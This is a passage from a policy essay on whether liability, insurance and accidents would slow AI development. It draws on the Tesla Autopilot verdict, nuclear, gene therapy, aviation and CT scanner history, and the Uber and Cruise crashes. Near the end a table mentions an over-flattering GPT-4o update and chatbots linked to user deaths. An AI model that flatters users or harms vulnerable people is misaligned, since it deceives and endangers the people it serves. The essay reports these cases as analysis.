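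Both the care level and the activity level changed, as Shavell's theory predicts when companies have to take the full harm into account. But most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, so drilling as a whole slowed much less than the small firms did. The only real loss was in expensive production whose costs to society may have exceeded its benefits. If the same happened in AI, work would move from start-ups to the largest developers, which already build many of the most capable systems. The Texas law was also a formal rule, and before it, ordinary liability had left small drillers free to risk damage they could not pay for.

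### Charging for catastrophes in advance

Weil has proposed a way to make developers take account of disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Courts can already award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's loss. Weil would have courts award them when a victim sues successfully over a smaller accident that revealed a risk of something much worse.

In the example above, the developer doesn't pay for $800 million a year of expected harm. Suppose the same careless practices also cause two small accidents a year. If courts added $400 million to the damages in each case, the developer would expect to pay the full $800 million, and would have the right incentive even if the catastrophe never happened. Weil would add these damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident would also reduce the risk of the catastrophe, so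 a developer whose chatbot libels someone would pay nothing extra for the danger of engineered viruses.

American law does not currently allow this. Punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. He thinks judges could change both rules but considers legislation more likely. A court would also need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and experts' estimates for AI differ enormously. In the example, if one expert witness put the risk at 0.1% a year and another at 0.001%, the extra damages for each accident would be $400 million under the first estimate and $4 million under the second.

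Developers might also respond by preventing small accidents while leaving the risk of a catastrophe unchanged. For example, a company could block its agents from the kinds of misbehaviour that lead to lawsuits without making the agents any more trustworthy. A catastrophe would be just as likely but would come with less warning. Weil acknowledges this danger, which is why he wants damages to depend so heavily on whether the same precautions reduce both risks.

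Weil's most important concession is that the scheme can deter only catastrophes that tend to follow smaller, more likely incidents. If small accidents happened once in 20 years instead of twice a year, courts would have to add $16 billion to each award to recover the missing $800 million a year. If they happened once in 1,000 years, the figure would be $800 billion, but the developer has only $200 billion, so it would be judgment-proof again. Courts also announce rules only as cases reach them, and Weil accepts that if AI improves very suddenly, developers won't have time to learn from early judgments what to expect.

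### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance could turn the risk of a distant loss into a yearly expense. An insurer that covers a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss has to charge at least $100 million a year to break even. If a developer could halve that chance by testing its models for longer, and the insurer could verify it, the premium would fall by $50 million a year. Managers might well delay a release to save that money now, even if they would otherwise ignore an accident that may never happen.

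An insurer can also make safety measures a condition of cover, inspect the company, refuse to pay a claim if the company broke its promises, or decline to insure it. Trout argues that this private regulation would be most useful for large accidents that harm third parties. He expects it to correct several distortions besides a lack of assets, such as founders' tendency to be overconfident and each developer's ability to benefit from the industry's good reputation without contributing to it. Insurers have sometimes funded safety work that nobody else would. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

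Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company has less reason to avoid a loss that someone else will pay for. It makes companies safer only when the insurer's demands outweigh this effect. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity, draw discouraging lessons for AI from the record of cyber insurance. Trout lists failures that Schwarcz and other sceptics have documented in insurance more generally. Insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, and encouraged box-ticking or the hiding of information. They have also at times helped policyholders argue their way out of liability, which can increase an insurer's profits without making the policyholder safer.

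AI risks may be even harder to insure than cyberattacks because AI changes so quickly. Insurers normally offer limited cover at first and expand it as they collect data on losses. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, do not think this will work for AI agents. The length of the tasks that agents can complete without human help is doubling roughly every four months, so insurers can learn little about next year's risks from last year's claims. They suggest that insurers test the systems directly instead, much as some already pay specialists to try to break into a client's network. Some of the team work for insurance companies or for Trout's own AI insurance firm, which would gain from such a market, but their account of the obstacles runs against that interest.

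Trout does not expect the market to produce the insurance he favours on its own, so he wants governments to make the major developers buy cover for catastrophic accidents, ideally from a single specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. This requirement would be a formal rule, like the one in Texas. Under his $20 billion limit, insurance could cover only 2% of a $1 trillion disaster.

### What insurers have done so far

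Most insurers have not yet charged for the risk of AI agents. According to Trout and colleagues, most of that risk falls under existing cyber, professional and general liability policies that never mention AI, which insurers call silent coverage. The insurer may have to pay if an agent causes a loss, but a company with silent coverage pays the same premium whether it uses agents cautiously or recklessly. For now, insurance probably speeds up the use of AI more than it slows it, because it protects companies from losses without charging them for the risk.

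This is beginning to change. Trout noted that in November 2025 Verisk was preparing to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Many American insurers use Verisk's standard policy wording, so its exclusions can spread quickly through the market. By July 2026, Trout and colleagues reported that insurers were starting to write exclusions to correct for risk they had not priced. A few were offering policies that explicitly covered AI, but on inconsistent terms.

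An exclusion leaves the risk with the company that bought the policy. If that company is a hospital or a bank using an agent, it may wait until the agent is more reliable or demand that the developer accept responsibility. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions. In another survey, over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for AI. These answers suggest that uninsured risk can slow diffusion, but they do not show that exclusions caused the caution. The answers are also self-reported, and business spending on advanced AI still grew by more than 300% in 2025.

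A refusal to insure the developer itself might have a more direct effect. Trout points out that developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to do business with large companies, so they would lose sales without them. These policies typically exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and cap what the insurer will pay for a single claim. Developers were therefore already largely uninsured against catastrophes in 2025, but they kept building more capable systems.

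Insurers have stopped whole industries by withdrawing cover, though only after a disaster. Trout and colleagues report that the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. They fear that insurers would withdraw just as suddenly after an AI catastrophe. That would greatly slow the use of AI, and possibly its development, but only after people had already been harmed.

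### Six years from crash to verdict

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while its driver looked for a phone he had dropped. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) described this as the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

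The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The company was still asking the appeals court to throw out the award in November 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), more than seven and a half years after the crash.

A payment puts less pressure on a company if it is due years from now. At an interest rate of 10%, a rough guess at what a fast-growing company could earn by using the money elsewhere, $243 million due in seven years is worth about $125 million today. The delay alone therefore removes almost half of the incentive, and the chance of winning or settling for less reduces it further.

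AI development moves much faster than the courts. If the length of tasks that agents can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double 18 times in the 75 months between the crash and the verdict. A jury would probably be judging a system that its developer had stopped selling years earlier. A developer that waited for the verdict before changing its practices would have released many more systems by then.

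The Tesla case also shows the difference between taking more care and moving more slowly. The plaintiffs' lawyer complained about timing, saying that Tesla had put Autopilot on the road "before it was ready". But the defects the plaintiffs alleged in the car were three missing features: limits on where drivers could use Autopilot, cameras to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Tesla could add all three without selling fewer cars, although developing them might take time.

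The appeal could matter for Weil's proposal too. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would cut them from $200 million to about $128 million. The punitive damages Weil proposes would reflect a catastrophe that had not happened, and could easily be 20 times the victim's loss. If courts consider punitive damages of nearly five times the compensation excessive, they are unlikely to accept his approach unless legislators change the law. Even a new law might not be enough, because Tesla's supporters also argue that the award violates the US Constitution.

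### Deterrence before any verdict

Lawsuits may slow companies even if cases take as long as Tesla's, because a developer can act on the damages it expects to pay without waiting for a court to order them. In Shavell's basic model of negligence, no court ever finds anyone liable, because everybody takes due care to avoid it. A small number of verdicts could therefore mean that the law is working very well. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the prospect of years in court can itself influence a company, since litigation is expensive and unpleasant even for a defendant who wins.

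But a future judgment can deter managers only if they have some idea of what it will be. Most plausible claims end in a settlement, so they produce no ruling for other companies to learn from. Many of the earlier lawsuits over Tesla's self-driving features ended without a trial. If developers expect an ordinary negligence case, the cheapest response is to do what courts are likely to consider reasonable and continue development without slowing down.

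Uncertainty can also frighten companies into holding back more than the law requires. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups and an insurers' association argue that the Tesla verdict will lead manufacturers to abandon new technology, including features that would save lives. Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the same court that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products. Both groups have a financial interest in the answer. If the lawyers are right, lawsuits improve products without slowing the companies that make them, but if the business groups are right, lawsuits slow development and may hold back safety features too.

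Deterrence also depends on how dangerous a developer believes its system to be. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a version of the winner's curse, the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win an auction and overpay. Suppose five developers have equally risky systems. Four estimate that the expected damages exceed what a release would earn, so they hold back. The fifth thinks the danger is negligible and releases its system. The threat of a lawsuit has slowed four of the five developers, but the public still faces the risk from the one that takes it least seriously.

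## What did accidents do to earlier technologies?

People who expect an accident to slow AI often have nuclear power in mind. *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that one large disaster could stall AI the way reactor accidents stalled the nuclear industry. It reports that the Three Mile Island accident was associated with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and that countries were over 90% less likely to build reactors after Chernobyl than before. Trevor Klee, in an essay for a forecasting prize, predicts that a well-publicised mishap will set back by decades artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

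Those figures are associations, and construction could have fallen for other reasons. CNAS and Klee both describe a slowdown that governments impose after a public backlash. So for each technology it matters how much of the slowdown the accident caused, and whether it came through customers, courts or the state.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operator errors led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident injured nobody, and people living nearby received, on average, less extra radiation than they would normally get from their surroundings in two days. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, reports in *Nuclear Power in the USA* that American companies started building no new reactors between 1977 and 2013, a gap that began two years before the accident.

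Koomey and Hultman (2011) argue that the US nuclear industry was already in deep trouble before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all cancellations came before the accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) repeat this figure. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year until the early 1970s to about 3% after the oil shocks. Utilities usually aim for 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30–41% more. Interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, a severe burden for plants that take years to build before they earn anything. France, Germany and the UK also had delays and rising costs without an accident like Three Mile Island.

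Koomey and Hultman accept that the safety rules introduced after the accident raised costs and delayed some reactors already under construction. They doubt that utilities would have ordered new reactors even if the accident had not happened.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take the opposite view in an unpublished draft, *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*. By their count, utilities abandoned only three reactors mid-construction before the accident, but 32 between 1980 and 1984. These cancellations are striking because the owners had already spent money on the plants. However, interest rates peaked in the same period, and the utilities still had far too much capacity.

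Poberejsky and Gex estimate what would have happened without the accident by using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match the rate at which the United States built reactors before 1979. They treat the mix's later record as what the United States would have done, and conclude that the country would now have about 200 more reactors. The method works only if nothing else pushed the United States away from the mix after 1979. But a 1978 law had opened American electricity generation to independent companies, so investors rather than utility customers increasingly bore the risk of a failed project. The draft's wider model also implies a grid with nearly five times today's generating capacity, and it is hard to see who would have bought the electricity.

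The accident probably led to the cancellation of some half-built reactors and made it harder for the industry to recover, but it can't explain why orders had already collapsed. Any slowdown it caused came mostly through the government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides when an American reactor may run at full power. Among the reactors still licensed in 2024, it gave none its first full-power licence in 1979, but started again in 1980. That pause is much easier to attribute to the accident than the 36 years in which no reactor construction began.

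### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compares how fast the number of operating reactors grew before and after the accident in the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear power plant. Growth fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country per year, depending on the specification. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, it fell by 0.7 to 1.2. In the others, the estimates range from no change to a fall of 0.3.

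This comparison has two weaknesses. First, every country learned about Chernobyl at the same time, so there is no unaffected group, and the effects of other changes since 1986, such as that year's collapse in oil prices, can be mistaken for effects of the accident. Second, reactors take many years to build. Makarin and colleagues point out that the American fleet kept growing after Three Mile Island and stopped growing after Chernobyl. But utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, so the reactors that opened in the early 1980s came from older orders, which would have run out by about 1990 even without Chernobyl. The size of the American fleet is therefore weak evidence about the effect of either accident.

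Their evidence on how the accident influenced governments is better. They looked at votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress between 1979 and 2014, and compared each member's votes as donations from fossil fuel companies rose and fell. Before Chernobyl, members were no less likely to vote for nuclear power when they received more of this money. Afterwards they were less likely to, mostly on close votes. The companies may have given more to members who were already turning against nuclear power. But a similar pattern appeared in Britain, where members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely than other members to speak against nuclear power.

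If Makarin and colleagues are right, the Chernobyl accident slowed nuclear power partly because a competing industry used it to influence legislators. This differs from a developer slowing down because it has lost customers. The Kennan Institute, a research centre on the region, notes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory, and that nuclear plants supply more than half of Ukraine's electricity.

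The slowdown in nuclear construction was long but uneven. World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* counts 11 reactor construction starts in 2025, a total exceeded in only two of the last 40 years. Nine were in China and two in Russia. Some combination of accidents, costs and politics stopped the democracies from building, but it did not stop these two countries.

### Gene therapy

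Gene therapy treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, often carried by a modified virus. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died four days after receiving an experimental treatment at the University of Pennsylvania. His immune system had reacted violently to the virus. The US Food and Drug Administration found that the researchers had broken the rules of the trial, and in January 2000 it halted the university's gene therapy trials. Gelsinger's family sued, and the university settled later that year.

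The government acted first in this case. Customers could hardly have done so, because no American company was selling a gene therapy yet. Patients could refuse to join a trial, but the FDA could stop it.

The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017, and it is hard to know how much of that 18-year wait was due to Gelsinger's death. Many early treatments didn't work well, and in 2003 the FDA suspended more than two dozen other trials after children in a French trial developed leukaemia. There is also no obvious comparison group, since any similar field of medicine would have had different scientific problems.

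The death also changed what researchers worked on. James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania trial, turned to finding safer viruses. In 2019 the FDA approved a treatment for a fatal muscle-wasting disease that uses a virus discovered in his laboratory. The treatment might have taken longer to develop if researchers had just waited for the controversy to pass.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The order of events is clearest for the 737 MAX. In October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Faulty sensor readings had caused the plane's flight-control software to push its nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, told airlines to instruct their pilots how to respond if this happened, but the MAX stayed in service and in production.

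On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people. Ethiopian Airlines and the small carrier Cayman Airways grounded their MAX fleets. China's regulator ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the plane on 11 March, and European regulators followed the next day. The large American airlines kept flying it until the FAA grounded it on 13 March.

A few airlines grounded the MAX before their regulators did, but the biggest American ones waited for an order. They might have given in within weeks without one, since passengers were already asking to change flights. Still, their waiting suggests that customer pressure alone would have grounded the plane more slowly and less uniformly than regulators did.

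The evidence that accidents caused a slowdown is much stronger for the Boeing 737 MAX than for nuclear power. Regulators grounded the plane in direct response to the crashes, and competing airliners kept flying, so a general fall in demand cannot explain the grounding. Airlines had to stop using the plane immediately, and in the United States the grounding lasted 20 months. But Boeing kept making the plane for about ten more months in the hope of a quick return. It cut production from 52 planes a month to 42 in April 2019 and stopped only in January 2020, by which time it had about 400 that it could not deliver.

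### CT scanners

Sometimes an accident leads an industry to do more. In October 2009 the FDA warned hospitals that the Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had changed the settings on a computed tomography (CT) scanner, which builds detailed images from X-rays taken at many angles. Over the next two years, the New York Times published more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation.

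Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, measured how inventors and manufacturers responded to the scare. Galasso and Luo divided American patents for X-ray and CT equipment into eight categories concerned with radiation safety and 132 concerned with other features. They subtracted the change in patenting in the other categories after 2009 from the change in the safety categories, to remove the effect of anything that hit the whole industry, such as the recession. They estimate that, without the scare, inventors would have filed about 1.6 patents a year in each safety category. Inventors filed about 3.4, roughly 110% more.

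Patenting in the comparison group was stable, so the result does not seem to come from companies moving engineers from the other features to safety. Galasso and Luo also tried comparison groups from more distant fields, such as ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and medical implants. In most of these tests, safety patents rose by between 56% and 87%. The increase was 36% in the strictest test, which excluded every company that patented in both groups.

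More products also reached the market. Manufacturers must notify the FDA before selling a new scanner, and applications for radiation-based diagnostic devices rose by about 30% relative to other medical devices. This evidence is weaker than the patent result, because a difference that large would occur by chance alone about 7% of the time. But almost all of the increase came from applications that mentioned radiation dose, as one would expect if the scare caused it.

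Some of the new safety features were simple, such as an alert when the dose passes a set limit. The most ambitious was iterative reconstruction, which produces an image by starting with a guess and repeatedly correcting it. Inventors had known of the method since the 1970s but shelved it because early computers took about 45 minutes to produce one image slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. After 2009 manufacturers invested heavily in it because it could cut the dose by up to 90%. At first the images were still slower to produce and looked unfamiliar to radiologists, so the companies gave up some performance for safety.

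The scare reduced the number of high-radiation scans among older Americans covered by Medicare by about 20%, relative to scans that used little or no radiation. Yet hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. Someone looking only at scan counts would have thought the industry was declining, when hospitals were investing in newer scanners.

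Customers drove much of the response, with some help from the government. The FDA concluded that the manufacturers had broken no rules, but it took longer to approve radiation devices after the scare. It also suggested improvements, which the industry turned into voluntary standards. Congress considered requiring certification of scanner operators but never passed the bill. The largest manufacturers responded fastest with the most complex technology, and seem to have gained market share.

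Galasso and Luo explain that a scare makes buyers willing to pay more for safe products and less for risky ones, so companies invest more in the first and less in the second. Overall, innovation is likely to increase if existing products are much less safe than science allows, and to decrease if they are already about as safe as they can be. AI agents are probably still much less safe than they could be. If developers know how to make them safer, this reasoning suggests that accidents will change what developers build more than how fast they build it.

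The threat of lawsuits can also reduce innovation. In an earlier study that Galasso and Luo summarise, companies supplying polymers for medical implants suddenly faced a much greater risk of being sued, so they restricted supplies, and innovation in implants fell sharply. Polymer suppliers could avoid the risk by selling to other customers, whereas a scanner manufacturer had to make its scanners safer or lose its business. The effect of liability on the pace of development may therefore depend on whether the company being sued can easily stop selling to the market where it faces the risk.

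### The cost of braking too hard

A slowdown also does harm if people use something more dangerous instead. Coal plants kill people every year through air pollution, even without accidents. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the reactors not built because of Chernobyl would have saved 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. They warn against taking the figure literally, and it does not account for accidents those reactors might have had. It also has the same problem as their comparison, since it should exclude any reactors that high costs would have stopped anyway.

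Poberejsky and Gex estimate that without Three Mile Island, the United States would have avoided about 2.3 million premature deaths between 1979 and 2020. The other American estimate is 141 million years of life. If each premature death shortens a life by ten years, which is only a rough assumption, that equals about 14 million deaths, or six times as many, even though Poberejsky and Gex already assume that nuclear power would have replaced all American coal by 2002. At least one of the estimates must be badly wrong, and both could be.

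Germany provides firmer evidence because its government acted suddenly. It cancelled extensions to reactor licences three days after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, long before investigators had established what went wrong. Makarin and colleagues cite a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, which found that closing half of the country's reactors cost society €3–8 billion a year, as power companies burned more fossil fuel and air pollution rose.

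The slowdown may also have made the remaining reactors less safe. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and that such reactors were more likely to have accidents. Accidents can slow a technology, but how strongly people react depends on how frightening the accidents are as well as how dangerous the technology is. Three Mile Island injured nobody but provoked a strong reaction, while coal plants kept killing people and drew much less attention.

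### The accidents nobody remembers

In all the cases above, the public could see that something had gone badly wrong, even at Three Mile Island, where the harm was slight. Nobody doubted which plant, laboratory, aircraft or hospital was involved. A regulator already had the power to stop the activity or demand changes, and regulators did the most to slow nuclear power, gene therapy and the MAX. No American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, so an AI accident of the same severity might have a smaller effect.

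These cases are also famous because of what followed them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 serious accidents occur across many industries and five of them cause long slowdowns. Someone who studied only those five would see a slowdown after every accident, when the true rate is 5%. To estimate the rate, a researcher would need to list the accidents first and then find out what followed each one.

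In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a lit candle to check for air leaks and set fire to a cable seal. According to the NRC, the fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two reactors affected. It led to new fire protection rules but not to a lasting halt. Among reactors that are still licensed, the NRC gave 12 their first full-power licences over the next three years, including a third reactor at Browns Ferry in 1976. An earlier agency had licensed another 12 in 1974, but only one received its licence in 1975, when the NRC took over, so a short delay is possible. Orders for new reactors were already falling for other reasons, which could hide a small effect of the fire on orders.

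The Lion Air crash killed 189 people and revealed a flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX's software, but for more than four months it led to little more than new instructions for pilots. If the same flaw had not caused a second crash, few people today would cite the MAX as a case of an accident stopping a technology.

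## What did companies do after driverless cars and chatbots harmed people?

Driverless cars are the most commonly cited example of accidents disciplining an AI company. When a driverless car hits someone, there is rarely any doubt about whose car it was, so the remaining question is how the company reacts.

### Uber after the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. By the time the software predicted a collision, it could no longer avoid one. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in that situation but to rely on the human operator,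 who was looking at her phone.

Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere the next day, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its right to test there. This is one of the clearest cases of an AI company slowing down after an accident before anyone ordered it to. But Uber could not decide alone when to start again. Pennsylvania, where its driverless car unit had its headquarters, also suspended testing, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that the state had to approve the restart.

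Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018, after a nine-month halt, but the slowdown lasted much longer. Before the crash, Uber had tested at up to 45 mph in several cities. In November 2019, 20 months after the crash, it was still testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh offices, at no more than 25 mph. It had permanently closed its Arizona operation, according to Fortune's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018).

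Uber used the time to fix much of what had gone wrong. It let the car brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable, changed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, and put a second person back in each car. In a simulation of the crash using software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and did not hit the pedestrian. The main technical repair therefore took six months at most. Uber expected a full safety management system, the kind airlines use, to take four or five years.

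Uber had warnings before the crash. Its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor, and those in which another driver hit the back of an Uber car may be weak evidence of problems with Uber's software. But in one case an operator had to take control to avoid a head-on collision. Uber did not respond to any of these with anything like its March 2018 halt, and in autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars.

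The crash also affected companies that had no part in it. Toyota and Nutonomy, a driverless car company owned by the parts maker Aptiv, temporarily suspended their tests on American roads. Accidents were slowing the rush into driverless cars, according to a Bloomberg New Energy Finance study that Claims Journal reported on in May 2018. Andrew Grant, an analyst at Bloomberg New Energy Finance, thought the accidents gave companies "breathing room", because they could stop telling investors a growth story. If he was right, some companies had been moving faster than they wanted to, and the accidents gave them an excuse to slow down.

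### The sale of Uber's unit

Uber sold its driverless car unit to the start-up Aurora in December 2020. The crash does not explain the sale very well, because a year after the crash investors evidently still thought Uber could recover. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, report that in 2019 SoftBank, Toyota and Denso paid $1 billion for about 14% of the unit, which valued it at $7.25 billion. Toyota was one of the companies that had paused their own tests because of the crash.

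By late 2020 Uber's driverless car unit was spending about $500 million a year and would have run out of money by the end of 2021. Uber had promised to make a profit in 2021 and was cutting other expensive projects. Chapman and Hull also mention a damaging lawsuit by Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and say that companies across the industry were realizing that even basic driverless cars would take far more time and money than they had expected. The sale to Aurora valued the unit at $4 billion, according to Reuters figures in Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020).

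The crash probably made the sale more likely. The company went nine months without road testing while competitors kept collecting data. At $500 million a year, those months would have cost about $375 million, though this is a rough estimate because it uses the 2020 spending rate. But the company needed to cut costs and its driverless cars were years from earning anything, so it had good reason to sell even without the crash.

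The work continued after the sale. Aurora had about 600 employees and Uber's unit had about 1,200. Hundreds of Uber's engineers moved to Aurora, which prioritised driverless lorries over passenger cars.

### Cruise after the San Francisco collision

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran taxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. It too had many earlier incidents, but it kept operating through them. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former senior safety adviser to the US road safety agency, lists several. In June 2022 a Cruise car stopped in the middle of a left turn and an oncoming car hit it, injuring passengers in both. In March 2023 another ran into the back of a bus. Cruise cars also drove through active firefighting scenes, and about 20 once lost their connection and blocked traffic.

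On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars 22 days later. According to CBS News, the legal grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED reported that Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Two days after the suspension, it stopped its driverless cars nationwide, which was more than California had required.

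The case is harder to interpret because Cruise didn't tell the DMV everything at once. If it had, it might have kept its permits or lost them for a shorter time. Part of the penalty was therefore for misleading a regulator, and Cruise would not have faced that part in a market without one. The fine was tiny compared with the loss of the permits. 6abc's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024) links to a report that Cruise would pay $500,000 for lying about the dragging.

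GM announced on 10 December 2024, 14 months after the collision, that it would stop funding Cruise's taxis. In a statement quoted in Carsifu's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024), it attributed the decision to increasing competition and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand, not to the accident. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 and brought in less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*, and GM expected to save over $1 billion a year by leaving.

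However, the accident contributed to the second reason, because while Cruise's taxis were off the road, Waymo expanded into the market that Cruise had planned to share. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* describes the business as costly and "full of reputational pitfalls" for GM, which also sells millions of ordinary cars and had more to lose than a start-up would. Here too, some of the work changed direction, as GM moved Cruise's engineers to its driver-assistance systems.

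### Did safety decide who won?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that market success in driverless cars has been "strongly correlated with safety", and they think safety was part of the reason for that success. They describe Waymo as cautious, Cruise and Tesla as aggressive, and Uber's driverless-car unit as notoriously lax. Waymo leads the market, while Uber and Cruise have left it.

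That is a correlation among four companies, and the safest of the four would be the most successful one time in four even if safety had nothing to do with success. Wealth might also explain both Waymo's caution and its success. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, is one of the richest companies in the world, and Waymo raised a further $2.25 billion from outside investors in 2020. A company with that much money can afford to test for years before it earns anything, and it can outlast its rivals. Tesla is a difficult case for the argument because it still sells its driver-assistance systems despite the $243 million verdict against it, and it started its own taxi service in 2025.

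The histories of the individual companies are better evidence than the correlation, and they support a weaker version of the claim. Each accident took a company's cars off the road for months, which hurt it competitively because road experience matters. But a regulator did much of the damage in Cruise's case. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the loss of Cruise's permit a big part of why it fell behind, and they describe the constant threat of losing a permit as a check on the whole industry. Their example therefore shows the combined effect of accidents and a formal rule, and it gives little idea of what would have happened to Cruise if nobody could have suspended it.

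Waymo has had accidents too, and they have not slowed it noticeably. In May 2025 it recalled about 1,200 cars because some had hit gates and chains. In December 2025 it issued another recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and in January 2026 federal investigators opened an inquiry after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. For a driverless car, a recall usually means a software update rather than a serious interruption. Waymo had already installed the update for the gates and chains before it announced that recall. When the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses picked up and dropped off children, the company declined and worked on the software instead.

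Meanwhile, Waymo's paid rides grew from about 100,000 a week in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 by February 2026, by its own count.

Whether the industry slowed depended on the accident. After the Tempe crash in 2018, several companies immediately stopped testing, though expectations were falling anyway because the technology was proving difficult. After the San Francisco collision, Waymo mostly replaced Cruise. Within ten months of Cruise's suspension, Waymo was probably giving more rides than both companies combined had given before. Driverless taxis might have spread even faster if both companies had kept competing, but passengers in San Francisco could still ride with Waymo.

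### Four chatbot episodes

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where it is much harder to show that a product caused a particular harm. Chatbots fall somewhere between the two. A conversation leaves a written record, but people can disagree about whether it caused what the user did next. Four episodes since 2024 show how quickly companies responded and what they changed:

| Episode | Change | Time since the harm began | What it affected |
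|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a Character.AI user aged 14 | Crisis-line messages and filters for minors | 8 months | Features |
| The same death | End of open-ended chat for under-18s | 21 months | Main product, for a minority of users |
| Death of a ChatGPT user aged 16 | Parental controls | 5½ months | Features |
| Over-flattering update to GPT-4o | Return to the previous version | 3 days | One update |
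| Sexualised images made by Grok | Limits on who could make images, then on what they could show | About 2 and 3 weeks | One feature |

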